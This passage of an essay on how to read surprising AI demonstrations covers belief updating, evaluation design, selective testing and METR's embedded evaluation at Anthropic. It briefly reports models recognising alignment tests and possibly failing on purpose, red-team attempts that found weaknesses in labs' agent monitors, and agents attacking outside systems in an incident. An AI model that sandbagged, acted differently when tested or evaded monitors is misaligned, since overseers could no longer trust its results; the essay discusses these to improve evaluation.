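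Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler (2025) found a similar pattern in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In their main experiment, people reacted too much to evidence that should have moved them from 50% to less than about 64% (a likelihood ratio below about 1.8), and too little to stronger evidence. The researchers think this happens because people usually know which way to change their minds but not by how much, so they adjust by a fairly typical amount whatever the evidence. They found the same pattern outside the laboratory, in sports betting and financial markets.

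An on-trend model such as GPT-5 is weak evidence in this sense. None of these experiments involved AI researchers or executives, who know far more than the participants and have far more at stake. The results make the pattern in AI less surprising, but they can't prove that it has the same causes.

### Measuring whether beliefs move too much

Forecasters can be checked for overreaction even before anyone knows who was right. The method, from Augenblick and Matthew Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), uses two quantities:

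movement = the sum of (new probability − old probability)²

uncertainty = probability × (1 − probability)

For a rational forecaster, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty, where movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Suppose the forecast starts at 50%, so the uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A first piece of news moves it to 80% or 20% with equal probability, which adds 0.3² = 0.09 of movement. The answer is then revealed. From 80%, the forecast goes to 100% four times in five and to zero once in five, so the average movement is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. By symmetry, it is the same from 20%. The average total is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 to zero.

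Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, goes to 60% after an exciting demonstration, back to 30% after a disappointing one, and to 60% again after the next. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 3 × 0.3² = 0.27. The uncertainty, p(1 − p), was only 0.21 at the start and has since risen to 0.24. A rational forecaster can have a run like this by chance, but a large group of forecasters who show this pattern on average is overreacting.

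The P versus NP market shows why the test needs many cases. At 5% the uncertainty was 0.0475, which is how much movement to expect on average before the bet is settled. The rise to 50% alone produced movement of 0.2025, more than four times as much. This is fine if such jumps are rare and most bets priced at 5% drift to zero, but checking that takes more than one market.

The test also doesn't detect forecasters who update late. Someone who ignores the news for a year and then makes one large, correct change will pass on average, because the test only compares the size of the changes with the uncertainty they remove. A single big jump is therefore weak evidence of overreaction, and repeated swings back and forth are much stronger evidence.

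### Learning from very few events

Organisations have a harder problem than forecasters, because a laboratory may see only one or two events that matter to its strategy. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes organisations that learn more from a single event by examining it in great detail and from several points of view. They also study what nearly happened and imagine what could have happened under slightly different conditions.

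The airline industry, for example, collects reports of near misses because collisions are too rare to learn much from. A near miss suggests danger because the aircraft almost collided, but it also suggests that the safeguards work because the pilots avoided a collision. The Hugging Face incident is ambiguous in the same way, because the agents attacked outside systems but the damage was minimal.

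Studying an event in detail can also mislead an organisation. March and his colleagues distinguish between a lesson that everyone in an organisation shares and a lesson that is true. People who retell a dramatic event often come to agree about its meaning, and they can mistake that agreement for evidence. An event also seems more important if it came at a turning point in the organisation's history, even if its timing has little to do with what it proved. DeepMind's staff could easily have remembered the Seoul match as proof of a general method when it was better evidence about the team.

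DeepMind could ask how it would have judged its methods if Lee Sedol had beaten AlphaGo 3–2, which was quite possible between players of similar strength. AlphaGo would have been the same program, so if DeepMind's plans for proteins would have been very different, the company was relying too much on the score. A lab can also check its judgment against its records of failed runs and abandoned projects, which are additional cases that outsiders don't have.

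### Why the table can't give a success rate

The main objection to learning from the table is that people remember demonstrations because they led somewhere. AlphaGo is famous partly because AlphaFold followed it. People also remember spectacular failures, such as Watson's move into medicine. The table omits the many demonstrations that impressed people for a month and then had little effect.

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained TD-Gammon, a neural network, to play backgammon at close to the level of the best humans, mostly by having it play against itself. The result is now remembered mainly by specialists. Although it looks in hindsight like a precursor to AlphaGo, someone who concluded in 1992 that the method would soon master Go would have waited more than twenty years, and a company that had reorganised around it would probably have run out of money before then.

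The table also leaves out the laboratories that saw a demonstration and carried on as before. Some missed a great opportunity and others saved a lot of money, but neither outcome was written up. Without those cases, we cannot tell whether organisations that react strongly do better than those that don't.

Selection may have created the apparent lack of connection between a result's distance from trend and the size of the reaction. An episode can become famous because the result was far ahead of trend or because the reaction was enormous, so the table leaves out results that were on trend and caused no stir. Without those cases, distance from trend and reaction would look less related than they are among demonstrations in general. A fair estimate would need a list of demonstrations drawn up before anyone knew which of them would matter.

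## How evaluations can be staged so that one result informs

Nobody can draw up such a list for the past, but laboratories can stage their next demonstrations so that people learn more from them. One obstacle is that whoever chooses the test usually wants a particular answer. Even an organisation that reports every result honestly can change what its audience does by choosing which test to run.

### Persuasion by choice of test

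*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case and must tell the judge the full outcome. The same numbers can apply to an AI developer. Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of being good enough for some job, and customers will buy it if they think the chance is at least 50%. Nobody buys without a test, but customers buy 30% of the time if the developer runs a perfect test.

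The developer can do better with a worse test. It designs one that every good model passes and that 3 in 7 bad models pass too. The chance of a pass is then

(0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 + 0.3 = 60%.

Half of the passes come from good models, so a customer who sees a pass becomes exactly 50% confident that the model is good, and buys. The developer has doubled its chance of a sale without lying, even though customers knew how the test worked.

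The test is also useless to the customers, at least if a bad purchase hurts them as much as missing a good one. They would be right 70% of the time if they ignored the test and never bought. They are also right 70% of the time if they follow it, because they are right in half of the 60% of cases where they buy and in all of the 40% where they don't.

Customers can get a better test by being harder to convince. If they refused to buy unless they were at least 75% confident that the model was good, the developer's best option would be a test that only 1 in 7 bad models pass. Customers would then buy 40% of the time and make the right decision 90% of the time. This works only if they stick to the higher standard even when they are 60% confident and tempted to buy.

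AI companies often have more room to influence their audience than Kamenica and Gentzkow's model allows. In that model, neither side knows beforehand whether the product is good, and the audience sees how the test works and every result. A lab can usually try a test in private first, and it seldom publishes how often a weaker AI model would pass. But a lab that oversells one AI model will find it harder to sell the next, a constraint that Kamenica and Gentzkow's model leaves out.

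### Design choices and the errors they prevent

Naming the target in advance limits selection effects, but only if the lab also reports how many attempts it made. The appendix to Epoch AI's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the number of attempts behind a score varies. Most of the hacking scores in it are success rates for a single attempt. Anthropic's test on programs that hold cryptocurrency counted a success if any of eight attempts worked, and OpenAI's test on simulated networks allowed 16. For a model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts, those three rules give scores of 20%, 83% and 97%.

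Evaluations should also report how much computing each score required, since o3's higher score on ARC-AGI took 172 times as much computing as its lower one. Plotting scores against the computing used prevents readers from mistaking the effect of more computing for a better model.

Hidden test items, which the common task method and CASP both relied on, stop developers from fitting a system to the answers, but a model can still recognise that it is in a test. According to METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit and colleagues had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability in 2026. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because the setting looked fake. Such recognition is a serious problem for tests of behaviour but a smaller one for tests of ability, because a model can't prove a theorem just by noticing that it is being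 tested, though it could fail on purpose.

Interpreting a score also requires an estimate of the highest score possible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60% to 70% of the 898 real software flaws in its test set allow the full attack that the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum. On that assumption, a model that scores 39% has achieved 60% of the possible score, and a reader who assumed the maximum was 100% would underestimate the model.

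Comparing AI work with human work helps to prevent overestimates of what AI can do. METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. Someone who read the benchmark score as the share of usable work would have been far too optimistic. Maintainers reject some human work too, so in a fair comparison they judge both kinds without knowing which is which, and the people have time and tools comparable to the AI's.

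Labs should also say what people contributed. METR used the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, to classify the contributions of humans and agents. A lab could keep a similar log of who chose the problem, suggested the plan and picked the promising drafts. Levent Alpöge's letter about the Riemann proof gave some of this information, but it relied on the memory of an interested party.

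The tested version should be the one people can use, or the announcement should state the difference prominently. Buyers of o3 got a different model from the one in the preview, and sceptics of Mythos Preview were often discussing an earlier version. A company may also be using a stronger model internally, so a full account needs scores for both that model and the released one.

When outsiders run an evaluation, the developer can't choose its own graders, as OpenAI did for the 2025 Olympiad. But outsiders may get worse results from a model because they know it less well or have less computing power. If the developer's score is higher, the two sides should try to find out why before anyone assumes the developer cheated.

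Finally, the result should appear beside the trend and the forecasts people made beforehand. METR (2025) did something close to this after an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. The programmers had expected the tools to speed them up, and METR's main graph showed the forecasts next to the measured effect.

METR considered a title saying only that developers overestimated the speedup, which was the better-supported finding and more likely to hold elsewhere. It decided that this would play down a real slowdown, so the title reported the slowdown. METR included as much context as it could about the programmers and their projects because it expected many people to see only the graph. It had learned this from its work on time horizons, which many readers took to cover all tasks, although METR was confident only about software tasks that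 a computer can score.

### Reporting rules and outside testers

The rules that governments introduced in 2025 and 2026 cover only part of this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice send more detailed reports to the EU's AI Office. Because these rules are about severe risks, they don't require a company that announces a theorem or a record score on a puzzle test to disclose how many attempts it made.

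Government laboratories test some models before release, usually by agreement with the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute can run the same simulated attacks on models from competing companies, so its comparisons are more useful than the companies' separate announcements. Non-profit evaluators such as METR do similar work. METR's *Updates* lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. It also lists three-week attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, in which the testers found new weaknesses at both companies.

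A test before release gives outsiders a short look at a nearly finished product, but not at failed training runs or the internal models the company already uses for research. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, are meant to fill this gap. In September 2026, several companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started.

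The terms had already changed a good deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the six embedded evaluators can publish without a veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require some redactions.

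Independence also depends on money. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with AI developers. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to fund such work, or what evaluators should see and report.

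METR has at least shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was of little use as evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

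### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of what outsiders can establish. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on the review and interviewed about 15 employees. The team also saw internal benchmark scores, computing data and staff surveys.

The team's central estimate was that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. Those numbers alone are consistent with anything from a slight to a large acceleration.

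METR's judgment also rested on evidence that readers can't see. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could report that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

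That is much better than a silent omission, but it doesn't let anyone repeat the analysis. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to trust both METR's honesty and its judgment on a difficult scientific question.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to check their reasoning. Companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists without a stake in the industry could take part, and everyone could tell careful evaluators from friendly ones. Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard, although METR had not published its prompts or code. The November review fell well short of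 it because of the redactions.

Still, the public learned things from METR that it would not have learned from Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less definite in private. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

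The public sentence was accurate as a central estimate, but it placed the result clearly on one side of a threshold when the difference was much smaller than the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

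Access to internal models also changed the apparent trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that scores for public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate of progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Scores for recent internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. This slightly supports the finding, because people are less likely to steer an ambiguous analysis towards a result they didn't expect.

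A second evaluator could examine the same redacted evidence and write its conclusions before seeing METR's. If the two agreed, readers would depend less on one team's judgment. Anthropic could also release the redacted parts after a year or so, once they were less useful to competitors. Mowshowitz supports going further and having Congress subpoena the full report.

### What vivid demonstrations are good for

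Careful benchmark scores can miss things that a striking demonstration makes obvious. Saturated benchmarks hide improvement, and nobody can build a benchmark for a skill they haven't thought of. In March 2026 METR described asking Claude Opus 4.6 to rebuild two commercial card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, as text-based programs. Two runs are too few to give a useful success rate, but they let researchers watch an agent work on the kind of long project that few benchmarks covered.

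Audiences may also ignore an index, as most programmers did until they tried Claude Opus 4.5 for themselves. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann, 2024) gives a reason to expect this. Participants learned about product reviews through either a statistic or a story about a single review. Over the next day, the statistic's effect on their beliefs faded by 73%, and the story's by only 32%. If a lab publishes only an index, most people may soon forget it.

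Stories don't always persuade people more than statistics do. In *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention*, Simon Zebregs and colleagues (2015) pooled earlier experiments and found that statistics had more influence than stories on what people believed, but less on what they intended to do. If this holds for executives, which nobody seems to have tested, a vivid demonstration could set off a reorganisation without changing anyone's estimate of AI's abilities very much.

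People generalise from a vivid case even when they know it is unusual. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias*, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett (1980) showed people a filmed interview with a prison guard who seemed either humane or brutal. The film shifted their views of prison guards in general, even when the researchers had told them that this guard was not at all typical. So a footnote saying that an AI demonstration was the best of 300 runs probably won't do much to stop readers generalising from it. It would be better to choose a typical run, or to show a success and a failure picked at random.

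### What openness costs

Some details are dangerous to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their December cryptography methods because attackers could use them, and a full record of how a model wrote a working exploit would pose the same risk. Success rates and the amount of human help are usually safer to disclose than methods, but an attacker could use the number of attempts to estimate roughly how much a similar search would cost.

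Competitors can learn from an announcement too. David Baker's group got close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with only an outline of the method, helped by knowing that such accuracy was possible. Anthropic treats information about computing and training as commercially sensitive. This is partly self-interest, but anyone who worries about the speed of AI development also has a reason to support it. Publishing a cost range instead of an exact figure would give readers most of what they need while revealing less.

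Sharing secrets with evaluators gives attackers more places to steal them from. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Embedded evaluators know much more than outside testers did, so a successful attack on one of them would do more damage.

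### A protocol for announcing a surprising result

Suppose a lab suspects that its next model will be unusually good at number theory. Its staff give a 20% chance that the model is well ahead of trend. Before running any test, they write a short document that fixes the following:

1. An outside group will write 40 new research problems and keep the solutions.
2. The model will get one attempt at each problem, with a fixed computing budget and no human hints. Specialists will try the same problems.
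3. A model on trend should solve about 30% of the problems, and a model well ahead of trend about 50%.
4. The lab will publish the result whatever it is, and will leave out only details that an outside evaluator agrees are dangerous.

The lab gives the dated document to the evaluator, so it can't quietly change the target later and competitors don't learn about it early. It also works out what each result should do to its beliefs. If the model solves *k* of the 40 problems,

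likelihood ratio = (0.5 ÷ 0.3)*ᵏ* × (0.5 ÷ 0.7)⁴⁰⁻*ᵏ*.

| Problems solved | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the model is well ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.04 | 1% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 18 | 6 | 60% |
| 21 | 76 | 95% |

Real problems aren't fully independent, so the lab should treat every ratio as somewhat closer to 1.

The staff also write down what they will do. Above 50%, they will tighten security at once, because this takes little effort and a delay could do harm. They won't move researchers to a new project until a second test confirms the result. Writing this down beforehand makes it harder to claim that the evidence led them to a decision they already wanted to make.

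The model then solves 18 problems. The lab's headline should be something like "Model solves 18 of 40 new number theory problems in one attempt each; trend predicted 12", because outsiders would learn almost nothing about the trend from the model's most beautiful proof alone. The first paragraph gives the cost, the specialists' score and the model version. Below it, the lab shows one proof and one failed attempt, both chosen at random, so that people have something concrete to remember.

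An independent team then gives the released version 40 fresh problems. If the model solves 17, the likelihood ratio is about 2.6, and the lab's belief rises from 60% to 79%. If it solves only 12, the belief falls to about 5%, and the lab should publish that result as prominently as the first.
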